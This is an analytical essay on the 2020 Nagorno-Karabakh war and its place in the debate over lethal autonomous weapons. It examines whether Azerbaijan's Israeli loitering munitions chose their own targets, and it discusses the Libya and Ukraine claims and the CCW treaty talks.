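# The 2020 Karabakh war in the debate over lethal autonomous weapons

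## What weapons did Azerbaijan use in 2020, and why did they matter to the debate on autonomous weapons?

Nagorno-Karabakh, a mountainous region in the South Caucasus, formally belonged to Azerbaijan, but ethnic Armenian separatists controlled it and seven surrounding districts after a war that ended in 1994. On 27 September 2020 Azerbaijan launched an offensive against the forces of Armenia and the self-proclaimed Republic of Nagorno-Karabakh. The fighting lasted six weeks, until a Russian-brokered truce took effect on 10 November. Davis, in *The interstate armed conflict between Armenia and Azerbaijan*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), writes that Azerbaijan regained about a third of Nagorno-Karabakh and most of the adjacent territory. Davis gives one estimate of about 6,700 military and civilian deaths, and a higher count of close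 to 7,000 military deaths, made up of 2,783 soldiers from Azerbaijan, 2,400 from Armenia and 1,779 from the breakaway republic. Armenian investigators later counted slightly fewer losses on their side, with 3,809 dead and 220 missing, a total that may include some civilians, according to Caucasian Knot's *Armenia's IC counts 3809 casualties in Nagorno-Karabakh autumn war* (2022). In September 2023 Azerbaijan took the rest of the enclave, and over 100,000 people fled to Armenia, according to the conflict-research organisation Crisis Group.

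Azerbaijan fought this war partly with uncrewed aircraft, including several kinds of Israeli-made loitering munition. Because of these weapons, the war became part of a debate diplomats had been having since 2014 about whether and how to limit autonomous weapon systems. Once someone activates such a system, it selects and strikes targets from sensor data without further human intervention.

### Loitering munitions and the Bayraktar TB2

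A loitering munition is an uncrewed aircraft with a warhead. It circles over an area while its sensors search for a target, then dives into the target and explodes. On types that carry a camera, a radio link sends video to an operator on the ground, who can pick the target and call off the dive for some time after it begins. *The Democratisation of Precision Strike in the Nagorno-Karabakh Conflict*, published during the war by the London defence institute RUSI, compares these weapons to cruise missiles. Loitering munitions are slower and carry a smaller payload, but they can wait over the battlefield and find their target after launch. Journalists often call them "kamikaze" or "suicide" drones.

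The Bayraktar TB2, the Turkish armed drone that became the emblem of the war, works differently from a loitering munition. A crew on the ground flies it and fires small guided munitions from it, and it returns afterwards. It can stay up for 27 hours and strike from roughly 8 to 10 kilometres away. According to *The Air and Missile War in Nagorno-Karabakh*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, Azerbaijan acquired the TB2 only in 2020, perhaps as late as June, when it had already owned Israeli loitering munitions for years.

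Popular accounts call both the TB2 and loitering munitions "drones", and they are easy to group because Azerbaijan used them together. The TB2 also carried a camera, which it used to find targets for artillery and loitering munitions and to film the strikes. In *Drones in the Nagorno-Karabakh War*, Hecht (2022) describes the destruction of a Tor, a Russian-made air-defence vehicle that could shoot down drones. An Azerbaijani drone watched it from a safe distance until it folded its antenna and drove into a garage. Several loitering munitions then struck it while it could not defend itself.

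The difference between the TB2 and loitering munitions is important to the debate on autonomy. The TB2 belongs to the same family as the American Predator, which first carried missiles in 2001, and a person fires its weapons. A loitering munition combines the search for a target and the attack on it in a single machine, which raises the question of who or what chooses the target. Anyone who credits "drones" with wrecking the Armenian army, and treats that as evidence of what near-autonomous weapons can do, is counting an unknown but probably large number of TB2 strikes.

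### The Harop, the Orbiter 1K and the SkyStriker

*Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023) surveys 24 loitering munitions and how much of their targeting is automatic. It identifies three Israeli types in Azerbaijan's service. Most of the details below come from this survey, whose stock estimates are from SIPRI's database of arms transfers.

| Munition and maker | Weight | Range | Endurance | Intended targets | Estimated stock |
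| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harop (Israel Aerospace Industries) | 135 kg | 200 km | 9 hours | Radars and air defences; also tanks, command posts, supply depots | 50 |
| Orbiter 1K (Aeronautics) | 13 kg | 100 km | 2.5 hours | People and unarmoured targets | 80 |
| SkyStriker (Elbit Systems) | 35 kg | 100 km | 1 to 2 hours, depending on the warhead | Whatever the operator designates | 100 |

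The stock figures are uncertain. SIPRI cautions that the types of weapon Israel supplied are well established but that little is known about the numbers, and Azerbaijan also built SkyStrikers at home. The Harop's range is uncertain too. RUSI gives 500 to 1,000 kilometres for the Harop and its predecessor, the Harpy, while the table gives 200. The smaller number is probably the range of the radio link, since the reference page *Israel Aerospace Industries IAI Harop* lists 200 kilometres as the communication range. If so, the aircraft can fly beyond the range at which its operator can communicate with it.

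The Harop is the largest and most versatile of the three. It can home in on the signal of a working radar, and its daylight and infrared cameras let it attack targets that emit no signal. IAI's *HAROP* (2025), the manufacturer's current brochure, also lists uncrewed boats as targets and advertises the weapon's ability to search an area "without prior intelligence". The version that Azerbaijan bought in the mid-2010s may have been less capable. The Orbiter 1K weighs a tenth as much as the Harop, and its maker markets it for infantry and special operations.

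There is strong evidence that the Harop saw combat. SIPRI describes its use in 2020 as widespread. During the war's first week, Hikmet Hajiyev, an adviser to the Azerbaijani government, publicly praised its performance. A video from October appears to show a Harop destroying the radar of an S-300, the longest-range air-defence system on the Armenian side. RUSI also reports that the Harop played a role in a strike on an S-300 site.

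The evidence that Azerbaijan used the Orbiter 1K is weaker, and consists mainly of social-media footage of a crashed aircraft and of a strike on an artillery position. The analyst who posted the crash thought the aircraft could equally be an Orbiter 2, an unarmed reconnaissance model. Bode and Watts call reports of the SkyStriker's use unconfirmed, but they also mention that Oryx, a group that catalogues destroyed equipment from photographs, lists three that crashed and were captured. Those three airframes are decent evidence that Azerbaijan flew the SkyStriker, but they don't show what it hit, and there is much less evidence for the claim that it struck moving armoured vehicles in large numbers.

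*Armed uninhabited aerial vehicles and the challenges of autonomy* (Barrie, Ebert and colleagues, 2021), a paper from the International Institute for Strategic Studies, includes the Turkish Kargu, a small loitering quadcopter, in Azerbaijan's inventory. Bode and Watts, however, do not count it among the munitions that Azerbaijan used in the war. Armenia had some loitering munitions of its own design, but it is unclear whether they achieved anything.

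### From radars to soldiers

At the start of the war, Azerbaijan concentrated on attacking Armenian air defences. TB2s attacked radars and jamming equipment, while loitering munitions attacked radars and missile launchers. Azerbaijan also sent old An-2 biplanes towards the Armenian lines as bait. (Barrie and colleagues write that pilots took off and then parachuted out, whereas CSIS says the planes were converted to remote control.) An Armenian radar that began to track a biplane revealed its own position. In one account that Bode and Watts quote, a Harop then detected the radar signal and dived at its source.

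Barrie and colleagues report that Armenia lost 60 surface-to-air missile systems in the first two weeks. That figure is somewhat doubtful, because Hecht found that the running total of air-defence targets in the Azerbaijani defence ministry's daily statements reached 61 on 7 October and dropped to 27 two days later. Armenia's air defences were weak in any case. According to Hecht, only the Tor threatened the TB2 and the Israeli munitions, and Armenia had about six Tors for the whole theatre. Armenia's short-range missiles could not reach a TB2 at its firing distance, and the radars of its long-range systems could not detect something so small and slow.

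Once Azerbaijani commanders judged the air defences weak enough, they sent the same aircraft against the ground forces. Barrie and colleagues name artillery positions, armour, supply lines and soldiers in assembly areas as targets. Meanwhile, Azerbaijani troops advanced in the south along the Iranian border and then turned north towards Shusha, the town that overlooks the regional capital. Shusha fell on 8 November, after a battle in which bad weather largely prevented the use of drones.

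This shift from targeting radars to targeting trucks and people is one reason the war interested people who worry about autonomy. A military radar emits a signal that hardly anything else on a battlefield does, so a fairly simple sensor can recognise it. Trucks and groups of people have no such signature, and telling a soldier from a civilian, or from a soldier who is trying to surrender, takes judgement about the situation. Bode and Watts list the use of loitering munitions against people among their main concerns. This use predates the 2020 war. In April 2016, a Harop reportedly hit a bus carrying Armenian volunteers and killed seven, in what may have been the first combat use of any loitering munition.

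### Why the loss counts cannot settle which weapon did what

Oryx assembled the best public record of Armenian equipment losses from photographs and video. Hecht compared it with the totals that Azerbaijan's president, Ilham Aliyev, announced after the war. The images cover nearly 60% of the equipment that Aliyev said was destroyed. Drones destroyed three-quarters of the equipment shown, or 563 items. Artillery made up 38% of those items, trucks 28%, and tanks and other armoured vehicles 22%.

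But "drones" here includes both armed drones and loitering munitions, and viewers can seldom tell them apart from the images. TB2s filmed most of the strike videos that Azerbaijan released, and in some of them a loitering munition hits the target while the TB2 only films. A viewer sees a vehicle from above, then an explosion. Photographs of the wreck do not help much either, because the munition destroys itself in the strike. The sample is also skewed, because the ministry published only hits.

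The stock estimates allow a rough check. If Azerbaijan had 230 loitering munitions of the three types, used them all, and destroyed exactly one item with each, they would account for about two-fifths of the 563. The true share would be lower because some surely missed or crashed, but it could be higher if the stock was undercounted. The TB2 therefore probably destroyed more than half of the items, though nobody can show this from the pictures.

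### What would make such a weapon autonomous?

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, defines an autonomous weapon by two "critical functions", selecting a target and engaging it. A weapon that performs both without human intervention is autonomous, however crude its software. A weapon that flies itself to the battlefield but needs a person to choose the target is not autonomous by this definition. States focused on the same two functions when they discussed human control in 2020, according to Bruun's *The group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems*.

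Other definitions are much stricter. For Barrie and colleagues, a lethal autonomous weapon system must be able to carry out a mission in a complex environment, distinguish legitimate targets from others, and abort an attack that would cause disproportionate civilian casualties. No account of the three Israeli munitions describes them as having such abilities. Under the ICRC's definition, however, autonomous weapons may have existed for decades. Many writers class the Harpy as autonomous because it attacks radars that match its programming without a human assessing the individual target. The Harop was developed from the Harpy and can still home in on radars, but IAI describes it as a weapon with a human in the loop. Much of the later disagreement over Karabakh comes from the similarity between these two weapons.

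"Human in the loop" means that a person must approve each strike. Makers of loitering munitions use the phrase widely, usually mentioning a video link and an abort function too. "Meaningful human control", the standard that many campaigners and states want, also requires that the person understand the situation and have the time and means to decide on each use of force. Human Rights Watch, in a review of what states said in 2020, groups the requirements into three kinds. The operator must understand the weapon and its surroundings, the weapon must be predictable and open to intervention, and there must be limits on how long and over what area it operates. An operator who approves a blurred shape in the last seconds of a dive is in the loop but may not have meaningful control. Bode and Watts suspect that control over some of these munitions is closer to nominal.

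### The UN talks in the autumn of 2020

States have discussed lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that restricts particular weapons and had 125 member states at the time. Since 2017 a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) has led the talks. It works by consensus, so a few states can hold it up. In 2019 it adopted eleven guiding principles, including that humans remain responsible for the use of these weapons. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations, had been pressing for a treaty to prohibit autonomous weapons that lack meaningful human control or target people, and to regulate the rest.

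Because of the pandemic, the group dropped the sessions it had planned for June and August 2020 and agreed to meet in September and November instead, with some delegates in Geneva and some online. The first of these sessions drew 56 member states, but not Russia. It ran from 21 to 25 September, ending two days before the war began.

The November session did not take place. Bruun attributes the postponement to health restrictions in Geneva, while Human Rights Watch adds that Russia objected to the hybrid format and denied that the September meeting had any official status. States did not agree on a new programme of work until April 2021, and they met informally that June. They scheduled the next formal meeting on autonomous weapons for August, nine months after the truce.

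## Did people or machines choose the targets?

Whether any of these munitions was an autonomous weapon in 2020 depends on who or what chose its targets. The makers of all three describe a human in the loop. If Azerbaijan used the weapons that way, none was autonomous under the ICRC's definition, and the war is mostly evidence about remotely operated weapons. Azerbaijan probably did use them that way in most of the strikes, but this conclusion relies heavily on sales material, and it doesn't show that the operators were in a good position to judge what they were hitting.

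### What the operator does

In IAI's description of a Harop attack, which Bode and Watts quote, the ground station programs the aircraft before launch to fly itself to a holding area. It circles there until an operator directs it to the target area, selects a target on the video and orders the attack. The Harop then tracks the target and dives into it. The operator can abort the dive and attack again with the same aircraft. According to The Aviationist's *Let's Talk About The Israel Air Industries Loitering Munitions* (2022), one operator can also keep several Harops in the air, using one to search and attack while monitoring the rest.

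IAI used this language before the war. IsraelDefense's *Successful Flight Demonstrations for IAI's HAROP Loitering Munitions* (2015), published when Azerbaijan was buying its Harops, mentions man-in-the-loop control and the option to abort. An early report by the trade publication FlightGlobal describes a satellite link through which the operator could select targets throughout the flight. If Azerbaijan's version had that link, its operators could have kept control well beyond radio range.

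Elbit Systems' brochure *SkyStriker* (2025) calls the weapon "fully autonomous" and, in the same sentence, says it strikes "operator-designated targets". These phrases look contradictory, but an observation by the political scientist Michael Horowitz, quoted by Bode and Watts, offers a way to reconcile them. He says companies talk up the autonomy of loitering munitions, when often the software only flies the weapon and steers it towards a target that a person has identified. Elbit's launch text, published in GeoConnexion's *Elbit Systems Introduces SkyStriker* (2017), fits that reading because it calls the weapon "remotely operated". According to IsraelDefense's *Elbit Systems Unveils SkyStriker*, the operator can call off a strike up to two seconds before impact and can order the aircraft home if no authorised target turns up.

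There is less evidence about the Orbiter 1K. Bode and Watts quote a 2018 press article in which the operator either flies the aircraft or monitors its video throughout the mission. An operator who only monitors the video might be able to stop an attack without having to authorise it.

The best battlefield evidence that people chose the targets may be a strike Hecht describes, in which loitering munitions hit a Tor after it had folded its antenna and driven into a garage. By then the Tor was presumably emitting no radar signal, and only the building was visible from the air. Someone who had watched it drive in almost certainly chose that target.

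### The Harpy is a different weapon

Some of the impression that machines chose the targets comes from the Harpy, IAI's older radar-hunting munition. Before launch, its crew sets a loitering area and the radar frequencies to look for. The Harpy flies there and dives at a matching signal without anyone approving the attack on that particular radar. If the radar goes silent, the Harpy breaks off and resumes circling. The crew decides to destroy any enemy radars operating in a certain area during a certain period, and the seeker determines which radars the Harpy attacks.

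IAI markets the Harpy as an autonomous weapon, but Bode and Watts, citing the ICRC, note that it is unclear whether anyone has fielded it in an autonomous mode. IAI also developed a data link in the early 2000s that lets an operator designate the Harpy's targets remotely.

The Harpy and the Harop are easy to confuse because they use similar launch canisters and ground stations, and some writers call the Harop the "Harpy 2". In October 2020 one website credited a "Harpy-2" with destroying an Armenian S-300 site.

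Azerbaijan does not appear to have owned any Harpys. Watts and Bode's data set, *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue (v.1)* (2023), lists Israel, China, India, South Korea and Turkey as users. Their report, which draws on the data set, adds Chile as a suspected buyer and reproduces SIPRI figures for Azerbaijan that cover only the Harop, the Orbiter 1K and the SkyStriker. A secret sale is possible, but SIPRI considers it well established which types Israel supplied.

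### Could the munitions have found targets on their own?

Many writers believe that the Harop kept the Harpy's ability to home in on radars. Defence Blog's *Azerbaijan’s loitering munition spotted during military exercises* repeats a claim that it can either home in on radio emissions by itself or attack a target that an operator selects on camera. The trade site Airforce Technology also lists an anti-radar homing system among the Harop's equipment. Watts and Bode quote several analysts who say the same, including one who describes the Harop as able to locate and attack targets "with no human intervention".

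The evidence from the manufacturer mostly suggests otherwise. Vayu Aerospace's *IAI's family of loitering attack systems* quotes an IAI source who says the Harop's designers replaced the Harpy's radiation seeker with an electro-optical one and put a human operator into the attack loop. IAI's current brochure lists only an electro-optical and infrared seeker, and Watts and Bode's entry on the Harop lists only cameras. When IAI announced a smaller munition, the Mini Harpy, in 2019, the defence publisher Janes reported that it combined capabilities of the Harpy and the Harop by offering both radar lock-on and man-in-the-loop camera guidance. IAI would have had little reason to promote this combination if the Harop already offered it.

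The Harop may not be able to home in on radars, although it is usually described as having both that ability and cameras. The trade press could have carried the feature over from descriptions of the Harpy. It's also possible that IAI sold some customers a version with a radar seeker, and nobody has published the specification of Azerbaijan's Harops.

A camera-guided weapon could still choose its own targets if it had software that recognised them. In one marketing text, IAI describes the Harop as searching for, detecting and attacking targets itself, but also mentions the man in the loop and the option to abort. Bode and Watts quote a 2015 press report that the Orbiter 1K could scan an area "independently", detect a target and destroy it. They conclude that all three of Azerbaijan's munitions may be technically capable of striking without human assessment, possibly using target-recognition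 software. But none of the three is among the eight munitions in their sample that they list as having such software, according to makers or others. Their evidence for a hidden autonomous capability in these weapons is therefore thin.

### The An-2 decoys, step by step

What a weapon can do, which mode its crew used, and how well the operator could judge the target are separate questions. A brochure is decent evidence of what the weapon can do, weak evidence of the mode used, and no evidence of how well the operator could judge the target. The decoy attacks from the start of the war show how hard it is to infer each answer from the one before.

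Bode and Watts quote an account from a 2021 article by Joël Postma, in which a Harop picks up the signal of a radar tracking the An-2s and dives at the radar. At least two sequences of events would fit this account.

| Stage | If an operator chose the radar | If a seeker chose the radar |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before launch | The crew sets a holding area | The crew sets a holding area and the frequencies to attack |
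| The radar begins tracking the An-2 | Another sensor detects the signal, or a drone crew sees the vehicle, and someone passes on its position | The Harop's own seeker detects the signal and matches it to the list |
| Selection | The operator steers the Harop there, finds the radar on video and marks it | Nobody examines the individual radar |
| Dive | The Harop tracks the image, and the operator can abort | The Harop follows the signal, and may break off if the signal stops |

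People and machines can also share the choice. The Mini Harpy's radar seeker can detect a signal and point the camera at its source, so that an operator can inspect the target and approve the attack.

Postma's account matches the right-hand column, in which the weapon is autonomous by the ICRC's definition. Yet Bode and Watts also quote Postma, from the same page, describing the Harop as "manually targeted through an electro-optical sensor". Both statements could be true if the weapon has two modes. If the Harop had no radar seeker, however, only the left-hand column is possible, and Azerbaijan must have had some other means of locating the radar. The left-hand column seems somewhat more likely given what IAI has disclosed about the seeker, but this is an inference from the equipment, and nobody has published a record of the attacks that would confirm it.

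The published video cannot show whether people or machines chose the targets. A clip filmed from a TB2 looks the same in either case. Even footage from the Harop's own camera, with a marker locked on the target, may not show whether a person or a program placed the marker. It also wouldn't show how long anyone had looked at the picture beforehand, or what they believed they were seeing. An attack in which the crew switched off their radar during the dive would provide a useful clue, because a weapon that worked like the Harpy would probably have turned away, whereas a camera-guided one could have carried on. Postma's account, as quoted, doesn't include that detail. The control station's logs or testimony from its crew would be even better evidence.

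In this example, the risk to civilians is about the same whether a person or a machine selects the target, because a working air-defence radar is a military target either way.

### Bode and Watts on nominal control

Bode and Watts published their report in May 2023 in collaboration with Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns for limits on weapons. Their catalogue covers 24 munitions, which at least 16 states have acquired. They class three as mainly intended against radars, eight against armour, and thirteen against people and unarmoured vehicles. For each munition, they record what sources state about automated flight, automated attack and human control over targeting.

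Bode and Watts worked entirely from open sources. Where they could, they started with material from manufacturers and defence ministries, then used the press, other catalogues and social media. They acknowledge that they neither used the weapons nor watched tests of them, that public information has gaps, and that companies may exaggerate autonomy to customers and play it down before the United Nations. The Turkish maker of the Kargu-2 changed its description of the weapon after a UN report on Libya drew attention to it. Most importantly, Bode and Watts do not know the rules under which armies operate these munitions, so they cannot tell whether anyone has used a given capability.

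All 24 munitions appear to have some automated navigation. Most have a human in the loop, according to their makers, and a majority have an abort function. Bode and Watts found references to artificial intelligence for only two of them, the Kargu-2 and the Russian Lancet-3. But they believe many of the weapons have a latent ability to select and strike targets without further human input, and that an army could one day decide to use it.

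They conclude that the quality of human control in Karabakh is uncertain. They could not establish whether the munitions struck populated areas, although some of the fighting took place in such areas.

The report's central argument is that sensor-based targeting potentially makes human control "more nominal than meaningful". One reason is that people tend to trust the output of an automated system, especially when under stress and short of time, and an operator may not know enough about the scene to challenge it. Bode and Watts rely here on their earlier study of air-defence systems, which included cases in 2003 when Patriot missile crews in the Iraq War shot down friendly aircraft. The other reason is that a crew can launch a loitering munition without knowing what it will hit, or exactly where and when. The longer it flies and the larger the area it covers, the more the situation can change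 and the less a commander can foresee.

### Is approving each strike enough?

One can argue that a person who approves each strike controls it. A Harop operator can watch the target and turn the weapon away during the dive, whereas a gun crew fires at coordinates without seeing the target and cannot recall the shell. Bode and Watts acknowledge the argument that loitering helps operators tell combatants from non-combatants better than they could with mortars or rockets. In discussing Ukraine, they also concede that some of their worries about operators under pressure apply to crewed aircraft and other drones.

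This reply seriously weakens the argument about space and time. Bode and Watts reason that ranges of 100 or 200 kilometres expose people and objects across a wide area to attack. That follows if the weapon strikes whatever matches a stored profile. But if an operator picks each target, the range mainly measures how far away the operator can strike, as it does for a TB2.

The psychological argument holds up better, though its force depends on what the operator does. Over-trust is a danger mainly when a machine proposes a target and a person confirms it. The makers of the Harop and the SkyStriker say that the operator finds or marks the target and the machine carries out the attack. In that case there is no machine suggestion to over-trust, but the operator can still be wrong. Someone looking at a small infrared image may mistake a civilian truck for a military one, or fail to notice that soldiers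 are trying to surrender. Being able to abort the attack two seconds before impact helps little if the operator hasn't noticed the mistake.

Human approval of each strike therefore rebuts the claim that the weapon was autonomous, but it does not establish meaningful human control, which also requires understanding and time. Judging whether operators had that control would require knowing how long Azerbaijani operators watched their targets, how many munitions each of them handled, how often they aborted strikes and how they were trained. Bode and Watts did not have this information, so their phrase is best read as a warning about these weapons in general rather than a finding about what happened in 2020.

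Their treaty recommendations do not depend on settling that question. They want states to adopt legally binding rules that would:

- preserve and strengthen real-time human assessment of each targeting decision, by operators who understand the system and the situation and are able to question its output;
- limit how long and over what area such weapons operate, for instance with a mechanism that disables them if the link to the operator breaks;
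- prohibit machine learning in their targeting functions;
- keep munitions that function as autonomous weapons out of populated areas;
- prohibit autonomous targeting of people, and confine it to objects that are military by nature.

Bode and Watts also ask states to publish more about operators' training and the control operators exercise. They call human assessment of each strike "the current standard" and want to protect it, so their report is partly evidence for the objection that people chose the targets.

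*AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues, 2024) states that loitering munitions typically need no human control or oversight after launch. The passage relies heavily on Bode and Watts, who found that most makers advertise the opposite. It also cites them as evidence that at least 14 models, besides the Kargu-2 and two others, have specifications suggesting that they can autonomously target individual people. In Bode and Watts, 14 is the number of all munitions that can carry an anti-personnel warhead, including those three, and it does not indicate who selects the target. The 2024 paper's claim about human control fairly describes the Harpy but has little support as a description of Azerbaijan's munitions.

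Simmons-Edler and colleagues are more persuasive when they complain that "human-in-the-loop" is losing its meaning and can now refer to someone who presses a button with little idea of what the weapon is doing or why. Recent marketing partly supports this. IAI's October 2025 brochure describes the Harop as "supervised" by human-in-the-loop mission control, although supervising a weapon is not the same as approving its strikes. Elbit has pitched a system in which one operator runs both a reconnaissance drone and the SkyStriker, according to Janes, and promotes it as a way to shorten the time between finding a target and attacking it. Defense Advancement's *European Country Orders Elbit SkyStriker Loitering Munitions* says the SkyStriker keeps a "man in the loop" even where communications are denied. An operator whose link has failed cannot see the target or call off the dive, so unless the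 link survives the jamming, the phrase can only mean that a person chose the target earlier.

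## Was the war a milestone in autonomous warfare?

The 2020 war probably involved the heaviest use of loitering munitions up to that point. Some writers treated it as a milestone towards autonomous warfare, or as the first war won by uncrewed weapons. Operators probably chose most of the targets. If so, it was not the first war in which machines decided whom to kill. Journalists and officials have suggested that machines may have done so in Karabakh in 2016, in Libya in early 2020 and in Ukraine in 2024. The evidence for each case is weak, and the suggestion about 2016 is probably wrong.

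### The bus strike of April 2016

During four days of fighting in April 2016, a journalist from the Armenian service of the broadcaster RFE/RL filmed a drone over Karabakh. Peck (2016), in *Kamikaze drone filmed in Nagorno-Karabakh conflict*, writes that the aircraft has the distinctive shape of a Harop. In the video, it dives behind a hill, and a loud explosion follows. According to the Armenian news site Massis Post, a spokesman for the Armenian defence ministry said that an Azerbaijani drone had hit a bus carrying volunteers and killed seven people. The video is decent evidence that Azerbaijan used a Harop, but the hill hides the impact, so the claims about the bus and the deaths depend on Armenian officials' statements.

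Nobody claimed at the time that a machine had chosen the bus. Massis Post called the aircraft "remote-controlled". iHLS's *IAI’s Harop Kamikazes Near Azerbaijan Conflict* quotes The Washington Post as saying this could be one of the first uses of such a weapon in combat, but that claim is about the type of weapon, not who controlled it.

TIME's *A Global Arms Race for Killer Robots Is Transforming the Battlefield* made the stronger suggestion two years later. It said it was unclear whether the seven were the first people killed by a killer robot, because the Harop could operate either autonomously or under human direction.

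This reasoning has a gap, because the only autonomous ability TIME attributes to the Harop is diving at radar signals, which a bus doesn't emit. If a Harop hit the bus, an operator almost certainly steered it there, unless the weapon was homing in on a nearby radar or carried undocumented target-recognition software. *Autonomous weapons and the new laws of war*, an article republished by the Washington think tank CNAS, also concludes that Azerbaijan probably flew the Harop by remote control in 2016. The article gives Israeli strikes on Syrian air defences as a likelier case of Harops attacking on their own.

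### A preview of autonomous war?

After the 2020 war, the drone specialist Ulrike Franke wrote of a path to autonomous war. The military technology journalist Kelsey Atherton made a similar argument in 2021, in Brookings' *Loitering munitions preview the autonomous future of warfare*. Both described where warfare was heading, so showing that people chose the targets in 2020 does not refute them.

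Atherton traces loitering munitions to the 1980s, when they were used to hunt radars. A conventional anti-radar missile, the American HARM, has about four and a half minutes to find its target after launch, while the Harpy, a loitering munition, can search for two and a half hours. Atherton compares the Harpy to an airborne mine because it waits for something that matches what its sensors can detect. Atherton cites Karabakh to show how useful loitering munitions have become, and concludes that they are a bridge between today's guided weapons and future ones that need much less human intervention, as armies shift their targets from radars to people.

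The weak point in Atherton's argument is the definition of loitering munitions, which is borrowed from *Army of None*, a book by the former Pentagon official Paul Scharre. Scharre describes them as weapons that search for targets and decide to attack them without any human being able to intervene. That fits the Harpy, but not the Harop or the SkyStriker as their makers describe them. If Azerbaijan's operators picked the targets on video, the war mainly showed how effective remotely operated loitering munitions can be.

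Atherton's point about jamming is stronger. Loitering munitions are especially useful where the enemy disrupts communications, so an army has a reason to let them finish the attack without an operator. Later events in Ukraine support this prediction better than anything known about Karabakh does. According to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), drones there now commonly operate without a constant live link to a person.

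In the week of the truce, Axios reported that Michael Horowitz, the political scientist who warned that companies talk up the autonomy of loitering munitions, thought fears of "slaughterbots" appeared overstated for the foreseeable future. The word comes from a 2017 film in which swarms of tiny drones use facial recognition to hunt people down. Horowitz said most military investments in AI would not be for lethal autonomous weapons, "and indeed none of them may be". Margarita Konaev, who co-wrote a study of defence research for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, said the research aimed to assist people rather than displace them.

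Horowitz may have been right about budgets and still have underestimated how soon someone would try an autonomous attack, because putting a small computer and software on a cheap drone costs little. If the reports from Ukraine are accurate, the first attempt came less than four years later, although ten drones attacking a stretch of front line are still far from the swarms in the film.

### A military revolution, or control of the air?

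The claim that uncrewed weapons decided the war is different, because it could be true even if a person chose every target. In the same Axios article, the military analyst Malcolm Davis called cheap armed drones a "potential game-changer for land warfare" after what they had done to Armenian tanks. The article treats making such drones fully autonomous as a further, even bigger change.

In *The 2020 Nagorno Karabakh War*, an article in a Royal Air Force journal, Whelan, a serving officer, disputes that the war was a revolution in military affairs, a change in technology and organisation that transforms how wars are fought. Whelan argues that the war confirmed the old lesson that an army is in great danger once its enemy controls the air, and that the decisive factor was how well Azerbaijan combined drones with artillery and electronic warfare.

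Local conditions helped too. Political and military constraints limited the use of other aircraft, and the fighting took place in a small area. Armenian reinforcements had to come up a few winding mountain roads, where they were easy targets, and many soldiers stood in groups in the open, apparently unaware of the danger. A country with better air defences or more room to manoeuvre might not have suffered in the same way.

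Whelan's case is persuasive overall. For instance, Azerbaijani troops took Shusha mostly without drones because of bad weather. But drones had already done much to weaken the defenders, and Whelan also writes that Azerbaijan's investment in drones "led to a decisive outcome". The disagreement is therefore partly about how to divide the credit between the drones and the forces that worked with them.

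None of this depends on autonomy. Whelan refers in passing to armed drones "and other autonomous systems", and phrases like this could easily lead a reader to conclude that because drones helped to win the war, machines chose the targets. If there was a revolution in 2020, it was probably that a fairly small state could gain control of the air with cheap, remotely operated aircraft.

### The Kargu-2 in Libya

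In March 2020, six months before the Karabakh war, drones attacked a convoy of forces loyal to the Libyan commander Khalifa Haftar. A UN panel reported in 2021 that autonomous weapons such as the Turkish Kargu-2 had "hunted down and remotely engaged" fighters (quoted in Conboy, *Response to report of killer robots in Libya*). Many people took this to mean that a machine had decided to kill someone for the first time.

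The quoted sentence doesn't establish that. "Autonomous" describes what a weapon can do, and "remotely engaged" would be an odd way to describe an attack that nobody directed. Atherton writes that the drones in the attack caused significant casualties and "may have included" the Kargu-2, but that it is hard to say whether a robot decided to kill. Even if a Kargu-2 did attack by itself, more evidence would be needed to show that it, rather than another drone, killed anyone.

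The manufacturer later changed its description of the weapon, but this doesn't settle the matter, because the company may have been correcting an exaggerated sales pitch or playing down a real capability. Evidence of how the crews set up the weapon would help, and the same kind of evidence is missing for Karabakh.

If the UN panel of experts was right about how the Kargu-2 operated, autonomous weapons were used in Libya before the Karabakh war. The panel had also used the words "autonomous weapons systems" about an actual attack, which mattered to campaigners.

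### Ukraine, 2024 and 2026

*New Scientist* reported a more explicit claim on 10 June 2026, made by Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who runs a Ukrainian drone company. He said at a press event hosted by Ukraine's embassy in London that the country's forces had tested fully autonomous drones against Russian soldiers in mid-2024. According to Sari's summary of the story in *Autonomous Lethal Drones / Autonóm, halálos drónok*, ten quadcopters flew themselves towards the front near Bakhmut, and each then used an onboard AI model to search a defined zone and attack whatever targets it identified.

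The drones had no data link, so nobody could watch the video or stop an attack. According to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026), people later flew other drones over the area and concluded that the test had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

If this is true, the drones were autonomous weapons by the ICRC's definition and killed people. But the account comes from one person, a drone maker. Sari, a professor of international law, finds parts of it strange. Armies normally test weapons to collect data, yet these drones sent none back. The drones could also have demonstrated their navigation and targeting without live warheads, which would have avoided the legal risk. The inspection flights don't resolve these doubts, because they could show the damage but not how each drone selected its target.

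Ukraine's government has not confirmed the test. Small Wars Journal reports that Ukraine officially does not field weapons that choose and attack targets without human involvement, and that it prohibits AI in the final stage of an interception. Other officials at the embassy event said the government was discussing with companies how to relax that rule, according to Tom's Hardware. Small Wars Journal also writes that the test, if confirmed, would be the first publicly reported use of fully autonomous weapons against people. This seems to conflict with the UN panel's report on Libya, published five years earlier.

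Sari argues that if the operators made sure there were no civilians in the zone, they had already distinguished soldiers from civilians, and the drones were less autonomous than the headlines implied. This complicates the idea of a "first". It is a fair point about the law, but it doesn't change the drones' classification under the ICRC's definition, because they still selected the individual targets. A Harpy crew delegates the choice of target in much the same way.

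Soldiers, however, can surrender or be too badly wounded to fight, and the law then protects them. Sari argues that drones choosing their own human targets would have to recognise such cases, or the people who launched them could be breaking the law. The drones would also have to avoid causing excessive damage to civilian property. Kokhanovskyy's remark that "everything it sees will be killed" suggests that these drones could not recognise a surrender.

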